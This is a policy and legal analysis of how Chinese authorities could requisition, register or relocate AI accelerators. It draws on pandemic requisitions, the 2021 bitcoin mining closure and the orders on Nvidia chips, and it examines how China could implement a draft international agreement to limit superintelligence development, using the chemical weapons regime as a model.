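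The owner cannot discipline the official itself, but it can complain to the official's superiors or to the supervisory commission, which investigates public officials. In the worst cases, an official could be guilty of abuse of power under Article 397 of the Criminal Law. Under judicial rules from 2012, an economic loss of 300,000 yuan is serious enough to prosecute, and one server in the earlier valuation is worth 2 million yuan. A loss alone is not a crime, so prosecutors would also have to show that the official had abused their power.

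### How owners have fared in court

No court appears to have ruled on a requisition under a mobilization, which is unsurprising if the state has never ordered one under the law. The closest well-known cases concern peacetime takings of land and buildings.

In one of them, workers demolished two houses owned by Xu Shuiyun in Jinhua in September 2014, about a month before the Wucheng district government announced it was expropriating the area. The district blamed a construction company. A lower court found the demolition unlawful and ordered compensation. The provincial high court agreed that it was unlawful but sent Xu back to the ordinary compensation process. In January 2018 the Supreme People's Court reversed the high court's ruling on compensation. It held the district responsible and ruled that Xu must receive at least as much as a lawful expropriation would have paid, and that the amount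 could not be based on old prices that would no longer buy a similar home.

The ruling on prices might help an owner of accelerators less than it helped a homeowner, because house prices had risen during the case but chip prices usually fall. The court reasoned that the owner should be able to replace what it lost. A cloud company would do better to rely on that reasoning and claim the cost of equivalent machines on the day the state took its accelerators.

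In the other case, Anye Group, a company from Shanxi province, sued the city of Taiyuan for taking back the company's right to use a piece of land. Anye lost in the lower courts but won at the Supreme People's Court, which reasoned that the state may not expropriate without paying compensation.

These cases show that an owner can win a lawsuit against a local government, though the state kept the property. They are unusual, since most people who sue Chinese governments lose and very few cases reach the highest court.

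Domino Theory says that China's judicial system is not meaningfully independent of the Communist Party. That nearly settles whether officials may take the accelerators at all. If the Party leadership had decided to gather the country's large clusters at listed sites, an intermediate court in Guiyang would be very unlikely to block the move. The company might not even ask it to, because it depends on the province for land, electricity and government contracts.

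The view is less convincing for disputes over money. A county that underpays is usually saving its own money rather than carrying out national policy, so the central leadership has little reason to protect it. Xu Kui told Tong that proper procedure preserves mobilization's long-term credibility and society's capacity to bear it. If leaders in Beijing believe that, they should be fairly comfortable with a judge ordering a county to pay for a year's depreciation on a company's servers. They might be much less comfortable if the award were hundreds of millions of yuan and thirty other companies were waiting to make the same claim.

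## How Chinese authorities have used these powers and administrative orders in practice

There is no public case of Chinese officials requisitioning a company's accelerators. The closest requisitions were in early 2020, when local governments took hospitals, hotels and medical supplies during the pandemic. When the state later wanted computing hardware switched off or removed, officials cut the electricity or told companies what they could buy, without using requisition powers.

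### The masks that Dali took

On 2 February 2020, the health bureau of Dali, a city in Yunnan province, sent an emergency requisition notice to a logistics company that was carrying 598 boxes of face masks through the city. Companies from the municipality of Chongqing had bought the masks abroad to help Chongqing's government. The bureau cited "related laws", Dali's top-level health emergency and its shortage of supplies, according to *Dali apologizes for requisition of Chongqing masks* (Tan, 2020).

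Chongqing asked for the masks back the next day, and Dali refused. The Independent reported that Dali said it had already distributed all 598 boxes, which can't have been true, because it still had 331 three days later. Global Times' *City slammed for intercepting mask delivery amid novel coronavirus outbreak* reported that the shipment also included 20,000 masks for Huangshi, a city in Hubei. At the time, Huangshi had 566 confirmed cases, Chongqing about 400 and Dali eight.

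On 6 February, Yunnan province publicly criticized Dali and ordered the city to return the masks at once. Dali apologized, returned what it had left and paid 990,300 yuan for the 267 boxes it had used, or about 3,700 yuan a box. The head of the health bureau lost his job the same day, and the head of the city's industry and information technology bureau received demerits (Xinhua's *Official dismissed over mask requisition in SW China* (2020)).

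Yunnan province then punished more senior officials on 24 February. It removed Dali's Party chief, mayor and deputy mayor, and gave lighter punishments to two other city officials and three from the prefecture above the city, according to Xinhua's *Yunnan punishes officials over mask requisition amid epidemic fight* (2020).

Zhao Peng of the China University of Political Science and Law thought Dali had broken the law by requisitioning masks bound for Chongqing. In remarks quoted in Tan (2020), *Dali government requisition of Chongqing masks draws public concern*, Zhao accepted that the infectious-diseases law and the Emergency Response Law let governments requisition goods. But a county-level government can do so only in its own area, and Zhao regarded goods in transit as cross-regional, so only the State Council could take them.

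The territorial limit comes from Article 45 of the infectious-diseases law, which, as translated by Conventus Law (2020), gave county governments their power "in their own administrative areas" and gave the State Council power across provinces. The rule about goods in transit, however, is Zhao's interpretation. Officials stopped the truck in Dali, so a government lawyer could have argued that the masks were in Dali's area too.

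Article 45 was also a poor basis because it let governments requisition houses, vehicles and related facilities and equipment, and masks hardly fit any of these categories. Dali would have done better to rely on the Emergency Response Law, which at the time covered property in general.

Zhai and Liu (2024), in *Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on the codification of China’s civil code*, agree that Dali exceeded its powers. They add that the masks belonged to the Chongqing government, and that the Legislation Law does not allow expropriation of state property. This second argument is weak, because the law requires a statute for taking *non-state* property but does not thereby forbid one government from taking another's goods.

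No court seems to have ruled on any of this. *Several sanctioned for mask misallocation* (Li and Zhang, 2020) reports that the provincial investigators accused Dali's leaders of disregarding national laws, but also of ignoring "political discipline" and seriously interfering with epidemic control. It's therefore hard to know whether the officials would have kept their jobs if the masks had belonged to a private clinic.

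The Dali case matters for accelerators mostly when they are being moved between sites. If 200 servers were being trucked from Guizhou to Inner Mongolia and a county on the route wanted them for its own emergency, officials there would probably not requisition them after what happened in Dali, however they interpreted the statute.

Zhao's interpretation could also help an owner resist requisition. A company that expected a city to take its cluster might load the servers onto trucks bound for another province, then argue that only the State Council could requisition them. The city would probably call that obstruction.

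Dali paid within four days of taking the masks. But the injured party was a provincial-level government that had the national press's support, and a private cloud company shouldn't expect to be paid as quickly.

### Hospitals, hotels and dormitories

Requisitions of buildings went more smoothly. Wuhan requisitioned 24 hospitals on 26 January 2020, three days after the city locked down, which brought the number of beds above 10,000, according to Xinmin Weekly (2020). On 2 February Hubei's epidemic command told local authorities to requisition hotels, guesthouses and idle factory buildings for quarantine, as Xinhua reported that day. The legal position was easier than in Dali because the buildings were in these governments' own areas and could not be moved.

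Compliance seems to have been high. Zhai and Liu list private hospitals, gymnasiums and university dormitories among the buildings that Wuhan took. Students did protest, however, after the authorities damaged their belongings in the dormitories. A city that requisitioned only the building of a data center could face the same problem on a larger scale, because it would have to decide what to do with servers belonging to dozens of customers.

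In February 2020, Guangzhou and Shenzhen, both in Guangdong, took the unusual step of passing local rules that let their authorities requisition private buildings and equipment, Zhang reports in *Two of China’s biggest cities given power to seize private property*. The cities probably needed these rules less than the headlines implied, because national statutes already gave them the power and local rules could only add procedure.

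Radio Free Asia's *China's Guangdong Passes Emergency Law Allowing Seizure of Private Property, Goods* quotes a Guangzhou resident who said people would cooperate more willingly if the government requisitioned its own offices first. An owner of AI accelerators might likewise argue that the government should requisition the state carriers' clusters first. A Hong Kong commentator, Liu Ruishao, asked whether owners would get reasonable compensation and whether officials might use requisition to settle scores. The same report describes authorities in Wuhan and elsewhere intercepting packages of privately bought masks and protective clothing, though the Dali case was the one that became a national scandal.

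There appears to be no public national total for what requisitioned hotels received. In Wuhan, more than 300 independent hotels and apartment landlords whose properties were never requisitioned gave medical workers about 200,000 free room nights, which they valued at more than 20 million yuan. When the lockdown ended in April, they published an open letter asking the city for grants, loans and rent relief (The China Project's *Hundreds of hotels in Wuhan call for financial aid*). Many feared they would close by June.

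These hotels had a weak legal position because they had volunteered, and the Civil Code's right to compensation does not cover gifts. If officials ask a cloud company to "lend" 1,000 accelerators in a crisis, the company would be wise to request a written requisition order, or at least a contract, before it agrees.

Factories mostly received orders to produce. They had closed for the Lunar New Year when the outbreak began, and masks ran short across the country. Legislators responded in Article 494 of the Civil Code, which now requires a company that receives a state purchase order for disaster relief or epidemic control to conclude the contract as other laws and regulations provide. Zhai and Liu read this to mean that suppliers may not, in principle, refuse.

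This could be a useful way to obtain new accelerators. In an emergency, the state might order a chipmaker to sell it 5,000 unsold cards, and the chipmaker would be paid a price without having to prove a loss. The order would still need support in another statute or regulation. It also would not reach a company that uses accelerators but has none for sale.

The pandemic also offers one example of engineers quickly installing equipment in a building that officials had chosen. Workers built Huoshenshan, a 1,000-bed hospital in Wuhan, in ten days. According to Xinmin Weekly, engineers installed its 200 ventilators in three days instead of the usual seven by starting work indoors while the ground outside was still mud. A cluster of ten thousand accelerators would be harder to install, because it needs far more electricity than a hospital of that size and the accelerators have to work together,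 whereas each ventilator works once it is plugged in and calibrated.

### Drills, ferries and drones

The armed forces and mobilization offices practice using civilian resources in peacetime, without a mobilization order. These exercises are fairly weak evidence about compulsion, because the companies involved have often agreed to take part. They are better evidence about whether the state can find what it needs and get it to the right unit.

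Thorne gives several examples. In 2018 the Shanghai Garrison organized a maritime drone exercise through a "National Defense Mobilization Alliance" of local technology companies. Private logistics firms have signed contracts with the army's supply departments and trained to deliver medical goods and spare parts by drone. In January 2023 the Ningxia military district tested a system called the "Operations Brain", which gave commanders in the field limited access to mobilization databases.

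The databases have been a persistent weakness. Thorne found complaints in the Chinese military press, as late as 2022, that organizations hid information to protect their own interests and that poorly trained staff treated the annual potential survey as a formality. Commanders who asked for an "apple" commonly got a "pear". That mistake would be easy to make with accelerators, and its consequences would be serious. A unit that needed 10,000 linked chips to train a model might get 10,000 cards designed to run small models, spread over 30 buildings.

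The military has tried to fix this. It began annual audits of the data in 2018, and in 2021 it issued a new index of more than 4,000 types of resource, including AI technologies. According to the first audit after that, the data was much better, but the audit was a self-assessment.

Requisition requests also pass through several bodies before approval. In Thorne's account of a wartime requisition, units send their needs to the mobilization bureau of their theater command, one of the regional headquarters that would run a war. The bureau checks these requests and sends them through the theater's operations center to the provincial military districts, and the provincial mobilization commissions approve them. Requests involving more than one theater go first to the national commission and the Central Military Commission's mobilization department. Richter and Rosen cite a military district commander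 who described the provincial commission as the highest body responsible for carrying out mobilization orders. A national plan to gather accelerators would therefore depend on about thirty provincial commissions taking similar action at the same time.

Some Chinese military scholars also worry about compliance. Thorne cites a 2021 article in which a professor and a graduate student at the Army Command College argued that the law leaves the requisition process vague and that the state needs better incentives for owners who help and stronger punishments for those who obstruct. Their call for stronger punishments suggests that some owners were not cooperating.

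Civilian ships are the best-developed case. China's navy has too few vessels to land a large force on Taiwan, and the Institute for the Study of War notes that the military has practiced with various civilian craft to make up the shortfall. The institute also points to China's growing fleet of roll-on/roll-off ships, which are large ferries and car carriers that vehicles can drive onto.

Requisitioning ferries works as well as it does because officials began preparing years before any crisis. Since 2015, technical standards have set out how builders of several types of civilian ship should allow for military use. According to Thorne, national transport regulations from 2019 compensate owners for much the same things as Shaanxi's measures. A ferry also comes with a crew that knows how to run it. Nobody appears to have done comparable work for AI clusters, so a first requisition of accelerators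 would be more improvised than one of ferries.

Researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology reportedly concluded in 2026 that China's drone industry could meet only about 60 percent of the country's wartime needs, even though China has roughly 70 percent of the world's production capacity. The 60 percent figure is widely quoted, often as a measure of how well mobilization works. Domino Theory, which relays it, attributes most of the shortfall to the difficulty of mobilizing civilian firms. That explanation comes from a separate article by the Beijing defense think tank Dong Fang Hong, which the South China Morning Post had reported on.

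The 60 percent figure is an estimate of supply against an assumed level of demand, not the result of a drill, and it would change with a different assumption about how many drones a war would destroy. Dong Fang Hong's argument that resources the state cannot quickly identify, organize and legally allocate are only "potential resources" is more useful here than the number. The Institute for the Study of War is more optimistic about China's prospects and thinks the revised Mobilization Law could help the military meet wartime demand for drones.

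Accelerators should be easier to mobilize than drones in one respect. The army would need factories to keep replacing lost drones, whereas an existing cluster can start work for a new user within days. The state would mainly have to find the big data centers, which civilian agencies already count.

### The mining closure of 2021

On 21 May 2021 the State Council's Financial Stability and Development Committee, under Vice Premier Liu He, called for a crackdown on bitcoin mining and trading. This set off a large movement of privately owned mining machines, which are specialized computers that earn bitcoin by repeating one calculation. China had a little under half of the world's mining power at the time, according to estimates from the University of Cambridge.

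Provincial authorities handled enforcement, and some acted within days. On 18 June Sichuan's planning and energy authorities listed 26 suspected mining projects and told power companies to cut off their electricity by 20 June. BIT Mining, a listed company with a site in the province, lost power on the evening of 19 June. Two days later it announced that a first batch of 320 machines had reached Kazakhstan.

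A national rule followed in a notice dated 3 September. The state planning agency, the central bank and nine other bodies banned new cryptocurrency mining projects, ordered existing ones to wind down and raised miners' electricity price by at least 0.3 yuan per kilowatt-hour. The legal basis was industrial policy. The planning agency keeps a catalogue of outdated industries that China intends to eliminate, and State Council rules from 2005 let the authorities raise such an industry's electricity price and eventually shut it down. But the agency formally added mining to the catalogue only at the end of December, six months after Sichuan had cut off the miners' power. An owner might have had grounds to challenge action taken before the listing, but no such challenge seems to have succeeded.

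The state paid no general compensation. It had not taken the mining machines, and most owners could still sell or export them. Courts did not help investors either. In December 2021 a Beijing court considered a claim by a company that had paid another 10 million yuan to buy and run mining machines. The investor had received about 18 bitcoins and sought 278 more. The court held the contract void as contrary to the public interest and left the investor to bear its loss.

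Cambridge's estimate of China's share of Bitcoin mining fell to zero in July and August 2021, which suggested full compliance, but it jumped back to more than a fifth of the world total in September. Hardly anyone thinks miners built that much new capacity in a month. Cambridge infers miners' locations from the internet addresses they use to connect to shared mining pools, and many of those who stayed in China probably disguised their addresses during the summer.

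Some officials helped with the evasion. Xiao Yi, the former Party secretary of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province (not the larger Fuzhou in Fujian), had backed a company that ran more than 160,000 mining machines there and used about a tenth of the city's electricity. According to state media, Xiao had officials write false reports and reclassify the company's power use to hide the mining. In 2023 a court sentenced him to life in prison for bribery and abuse of power. The energy inspections and computing registers that would help Beijing find accelerators also depend on local officials.

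Mining machines were also unusually easy to move, because they need little besides power and a modest internet connection. Many owners already trucked them to Sichuan each spring for cheap hydropower and back north in the autumn, when the rivers ran low. Even so, bitcoin's total computing power fell by about half between May and July 2021 and took until around December to recover. Much of the hardware spent months in warehouses or in transit while owners looked for buildings with enough electricity.

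### The orders on foreign AI chips

In 2025 officials turned to AI accelerators, aiming to make Chinese companies buy Chinese chips. They published almost nothing, so the details come from news reports citing unnamed people at the companies and agencies involved.

The first orders concerned chip purchases. At the end of July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, and officials then discouraged companies from buying it. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and other large companies to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. Some of the companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of these chips.

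The second kind of order affected chips already installed. Reuters reported in November 2025 that regulators had told data centers with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips in new projects. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove any installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy foreign chips. Officials would decide case by case on projects that were further along.

A government can attach conditions to its funding, so the legal basis for restricting publicly funded purchases is fairly simple. The basis for restricting private purchases is much less clear. The regulator cited the Cybersecurity Law and two data laws when it summoned Nvidia, but none of them obviously lets it tell a private company to stop buying a product it has not formally banned. The companies seem to have obeyed anyway, and an instruction given in a meeting leaves them no document to challenge in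 court.

No compensation scheme is known for either kind of order. A state-funded project that removed installed chips could presumably sell them to a private company, and Nvidia hardware prices in China were high enough that it might not have lost much money. Companies could also easily get around the purchasing orders by renting the same or better chips in Southeast Asia.

The position on purchases shifted in early 2026, after the US government agreed to let Nvidia sell its more powerful H200 in China. In mid-January, Chinese customs officers told import agents that the chip was not permitted. By the end of the month, Reuters reported, the Chinese government had approved a first batch of several hundred thousand for a few large technology companies. This is closer to a permit system than to a ban, with officials deciding which companies may have foreign accelerators and how many. The government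 never publicly announced the instruction on state-funded data centers, and it does not seem to have publicly withdrawn it.

### Stopping machines and choosing where they go

| Case | Who gave the order | Legal basis | Speed | Payment to owners | Resistance or evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masks in Dali, 2020 | City health bureau | Emergency statutes, probably exceeded | Immediate, reversed in four days | 990,300 yuan for masks used | Chongqing protested |
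| Buildings in Hubei, 2020 | City and provincial authorities | Emergency statutes | Days | Owed by statute, no public total | Student protests |
| Mining closure, 2021 | Central committee, then provinces | Industrial policy, partly completed afterwards | Two days in Sichuan, months nationally | None | Widespread hidden mining |
| Purchases of Nvidia chips, 2025 | Internet regulator | Unpublished | Days or weeks | None known | Rental abroad |
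| Foreign chips in state-funded data centers, 2025 | Regulators | Probably conditions on state funding | Unclear | None known | Unclear |

Officials got quick results when they wanted to stop an activity. A government that controls the power grid can shut down a large cluster in an afternoon, and the owner will probably not challenge it in court. The mining closure would be a good precedent if the aim were only to keep accelerators from running.

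Relocation also requires a destination, and there is little precedent for the authorities assigning one. In 2021 the government did not mind where bitcoin-mining machines went, so owners moved many to Kazakhstan and the United States and hid others. Officials who wanted accelerators at listed sites would have to prevent this with an export ban and checks on large electricity users, and have the sites ready. ChinaTalk's count of roughly 4.4 million chips implies a demand of several gigawatts, comparable to what China's bitcoin miners were using before the closure. The rest of the world took about half a year to accommodate the machines that moved abroad, and AI clusters need better buildings than mining machines do.

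Owners might also resist more than they did in any of these cases. A mask costs a few yuan and a mining machine a few thousand dollars, but a cluster of accelerators may be its owner's main asset. Miners who disliked the new rules could move and operate elsewhere. An AI company that could neither leave nor keep running would have more reason to bargain, hide chips or sue. The large cloud companies would most likely still comply, as they did over Nvidia. Holders of a few hundred smuggled chips are harder to predict, but judging by how miners responded in 2021, many might keep a low profile and wait.

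## Relocation in peacetime to honour an international agreement

The orders on mining machines and Nvidia chips served China's own policies, so Beijing could drop them at any time. If China agreed with other countries to gather accelerators in monitored buildings, those countries would want to check that it had done so. The requisition powers are poorly suited to that purpose, but the legislature could quickly write new rules, which might not require taking anyone's chips.

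### What one draft agreement would ask of China

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full treaty text with commentary. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of advanced AI. Their draft is meant to stop anyone from building an AI capable of destroying humanity until people know how to make such systems safe, which they think could take decades. The United States and China would run the agreement together at first, and a technical body would organize inspections. The researchers acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet.

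Article V of the draft covers any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force, each country must find these clusters, bring them into declared facilities and register the chips, with serial numbers where available. It must update the register at least every 90 days. Before moving any AI chips, it must give 14 days' notice and get the technical body's approval.

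The draft's memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes matters a lot in China because the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, is slow but has 96 gigabytes of memory. A cluster would need 107 H20s to exceed the speed limit but only 14 to exceed the memory limit, so two ordinary eight-chip servers would be enough. By comparison, Shanghai's register of computing centers can omit a room with nearly 200 H100s.

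The draft does not require governments to own the chips. Private owners can keep large data centers where they are if they accept monitoring. Smaller clusters may have to move into a bigger data center, and their owners would then log in remotely, as cloud customers already do. China could therefore meet most of Article V without expropriating any accelerators.

### Testing the existing powers

No existing power covers all of this in peacetime. Mobilization depends on a threat, and its legal purpose is to strengthen national defense. Emergency requisition ends when the emergency does. Some powers come close to a single step:

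| What the draft requires | Closest existing power | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| A register of all covered clusters | Registration of computing centers, and the potential survey | Small clusters can escape registration, and neither system provides for giving the data to foreign inspectors |
| Moving small clusters to declared sites | Evacuation or industry controls under the Mobilization Law | Both need mobilization, and evacuation is for protection from war damage |
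| Keeping them there for years | Expropriation under the Mobilization Law | It needs mobilization and a shortage of reserves, and it takes more from the owner than the draft asks |
| Approval of later moves | Limits on the movement of goods | They need mobilization, and Chinese authorities would decide, not an international body |
| Foreign inspectors in private data centers | None | The requisition and emergency statutes do not provide for them |

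A government lawyer could still make a case for mobilization. The draft's preamble expresses alarm that superintelligence would kill everyone. If the Standing Committee ratified a treaty with that preamble, the body that decides on mobilization would already have accepted that a grave threat existed. The lawyer could call it a threat to China's security, or to its development interests, because extinction would end them. Under Article 47 of the National Defense Law, in China Daily's translation, the state "shall" mobilize when either is threatened.

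This argument makes a fairly good case that there is a threat, but it does not fit the purpose of mobilization well. In the interview with 佟, Xu Kui linked mobilization in emerging fields such as AI to winning wars. Hoffman similarly describes the draft revision's technology provisions as a way to make civilian technology a foundation for military operations. The agreement would do almost the opposite, since it would stop large clusters from training the models that the armed forces might most want. Article 2 of the Mobilization Law, as published by 人民日报, also describes mobilization as ensuring a rapid switch between peace and war, which fits poorly with a monitoring scheme meant to last for decades.

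A Chinese mobilization order would also look alarming to other governments, which watch for one as a possible sign of war. The same order would allow officials to call up reservists and control the movement of goods. Washington would have to trust that Beijing had issued it only to carry out their agreement.

Beijing could instead privately tell the large cloud companies to cooperate, as it did over Nvidia's chips, and they would probably obey. But the other countries could not verify an unpublished instruction, and it might never reach small owners, such as a university department with three servers.

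### From a treaty to a duty on a company

The president's signature alone would not bind China to the agreement. Under the Constitution, the Standing Committee decides whether to ratify treaties and important agreements. The treaty procedure law of 1990 requires ratification for several kinds of agreement, including political treaties and agreements whose terms differ from Chinese statutes. An agreement on superintelligence would very likely need ratification on both grounds. After signature, the foreign ministry and the other departments involved send the text to the State Council, which reviews it and passes it to the Standing Committee. The president then ratifies it in line with the committee's decision.

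The Foreign Relations Law, in force since July 2023, requires the state to perform its treaty obligations in good faith (Article 30) and to take appropriate measures to implement them (Article 31). These duties are general, and neither article authorises officials to move a company's equipment.

Article 31 also provides that implementing a treaty must not harm China's sovereignty, national security or public interests. An official who wanted to keep inspectors out of a data center could cite that sentence. Citing it would not excuse China under international law, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which China joined in 1997, does not let a country use its domestic law to justify breaking a treaty.

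China's Constitution does not settle whether a ratified treaty can bind a Chinese company without further legislation. In commercial disputes, Chinese courts directly apply some treaties, such as the United Nations Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods. A government lawyer could argue that a treaty ratified by the Standing Committee has the same rank as a statute, and so satisfies the rule that only a statute may authorize expropriation or requisition.

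That would be a weak basis for moving chips, even if the lawyer were right about the treaty's rank. The draft places its duties on "each Party", which means governments. Article V doesn't specify where a company in Guiyang would have to take its servers, by what date or at whose expense. The company could reasonably say that China had promised to make rules and had not yet made them.

A binding United Nations Security Council resolution would apply to companies a little more directly. Under Article 35 of the Foreign Relations Law, the foreign ministry publishes notice of sanctions resolutions and related measures, and organizations in China must comply with them. But ministries and provinces enforce the resolutions and measures within their existing powers, so a resolution would probably not give a ministry a new power to relocate accelerators.

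### The chemical weapons precedent

China has already solved a similar problem for chemicals. It signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993. In December 1995, before the convention bound China, the State Council issued regulations on controlled chemicals that contained the main rules for companies. The Standing Committee ratified the convention a year later, four months before it took effect.

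The regulations apply to private companies as well as state-owned ones. A company that makes, sells or uses controlled chemicals must report its data and purposes to the authorities and accept inspections. Officials can fine a company up to 200,000 yuan for producing these chemicals in breach of the rules, and can confiscate chemicals that it trades illegally.

The rule for the most dangerous class of chemicals, which includes sarin, is the closest parallel to relocating accelerators. A company may produce these chemicals only with approval, for research, medical or protective purposes, and in small facilities that the authorities designate. The state does not need to seize a laboratory's equipment, because making them anywhere else is illegal.

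The State Council could write similar rules for accelerators that ban running a cluster above the draft's limit outside a declared facility, require those facilities to be licensed and make owners report their chips. The Administrative Licensing Law lets the State Council create licenses by regulation where no statute has done so. The industry ministry could run the system, since it administers the chemical rules and already registers computing centers.

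Suppose the company in Guiyang has three servers with eight H100s each. Under such rules, it could rent space in a declared data center across the city, move the servers there and work on them remotely. Because the company would still own and use the machines, this looks more like a licensing rule than a requisition, so the State Council might not need a new statute.

A statute would be safer, though, because the owner might lose some uses of the chips as well as their original location. The draft prohibits new training runs that use more than 10^24 operations in total, and requires approval and monitoring above 10^22. At 16-bit precision and half of peak speed, the company's 24 H100s would take about ten days to reach the lower limit and nearly three years to reach the upper one, so the ban might hardly affect it. A developer with 10,000 accelerators would reach the upper limit in about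 two and a half days, and could lose the main use it bought them for.

If officials went further and locked machines away, an owner could argue that the State Council had requisitioned them without a statute. This is a realistic worry because, according to the draft's commentary, inspectors would check that some chips are powered off if they are not safe to use.

The Chinese rules would also have to be easy to adjust. Under the draft, the head of the technical body can immediately change the size at which a cluster is covered, for 30 days, when inaction would pose a security risk. A Chinese statute that fixed the limit at 16 H100s would soon no longer match the agreement. The chemical regulations avoid this problem by naming the chemicals in a separate list, which ministries can update with the State Council's approval.

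Mainland rules would not automatically cover Hong Kong. For chemical weapons, Hong Kong passed its own ordinance in 2003, six years after the convention took effect. Under an AI agreement with a 120-day deadline, Hong Kong would have to legislate much sooner, since owners might otherwise move small clusters there. Chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia would be Malaysia's responsibility if it joined, because Article V assigns responsibility by the chips' location.

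### How quickly the legislature could act

The revision of the Mobilization Law took four months from first reading to adoption, as CPPR's *China National Defense Mobilization law* also notes, but most of the work came before that. The draft agreement allows only about four months for the entire consolidation. China would therefore do better to follow the chemical weapons example and finish its law before the agreement took effect.

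The Standing Committee can move much faster if the leadership wants it to. After the coronavirus outbreak drew attention to the wildlife trade, an official of the Legislative Affairs Commission said on 10 February 2020 that lawmakers planned to revise the wildlife protection law. A week later the Council of Chairpersons put a separate draft decision on the agenda. The Standing Committee passed it on 24 February, and it took effect the same day. The decision banned people from eating most land-dwelling wild animals, including farmed ones that had been legal to sell.

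A decision also suspended parts of the old Mobilization Law in October 2021, and the National People's Congress (2021) published it in English. A decision on accelerators could likewise suspend parts of any statute that prevented their relocation. Since 2023, the Legislation Law has expressly allowed the Standing Committee to vote on a bill after a single session in urgent circumstances. An AI agreement might count as urgent, particularly if the other countries were waiting for China to ratify it.

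A decision made quickly can leave important details unsettled. The wildlife decision did not make clear whether farmed frogs and turtles were banned, and the agriculture ministry had to explain in March which of them people could still eat. The decision also left compensation largely to local governments. Hunan province later offered breeders 75 yuan a kilogram for bamboo rats, but the decision gave no way to work out that price. A two-page decision on accelerators could leave coverage and compensation just as unclear for gaming cards, half-finished data centers and chips that belong to a leasing company, with far more money at stake.

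The law would probably not be the slowest part of relocation. Scher and colleagues think governments could locate large data centers in days or weeks, but that moving smaller clusters could take longer because the declared facilities might need more space and power. They suggest that countries could instead declare clusters in stages, starting with those of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents within 10 days, then those of more than 10,000 in the following 30 days, and smaller ones later. This order would also suit Chinese officials, who already know where the large data centers are.

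### What inspectors would meet

Chinese law would make it risky to give foreign inspectors the information they need. The State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, covers secrets in defense, science and technology, and economic and social development. A list of one company's accelerators might not be secret, but a national list with locations and users could well be. The Data Security Law also forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. It is unclear whether inspectors from an international organization would count as such a body. A careful data center manager would refuse to answer even simple questions without written permission.

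The legislature or the State Council could remove most of that risk by specifying what inspectors may see. The authority that classified the information, or its superior, can also declassify it. The State Secrets Law could also help the agreement, because it protects information that China has promised other countries to keep confidential, which could include whatever Chinese inspectors learned in American data centers.

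China has received hundreds of inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In a challenge inspection, which a country can request when it suspects cheating, the convention lets the inspected country remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers to protect sensitive information unrelated to chemical weapons. These precautions work reasonably well in a chemical plant, where inspectors mostly care about tanks, pipes and samples. In a data center, inspectors could still count the accelerators if the host logged off the computers, but they would learn very little about what the chips had been used for.

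The draft would give inspectors much more access than that. They are expected to have continuing physical access to the chips at first, and the technical body's staff could see the data used in monitored training runs, with restrictions to protect trade secrets and classified material. Article V makes no exception for military clusters. If an army unit used 500 accelerators to analyze satellite images, China would have to put the chips in a declared facility and list them for the technical body, and a senior military official would have to agree to let a foreign inspector into the room.
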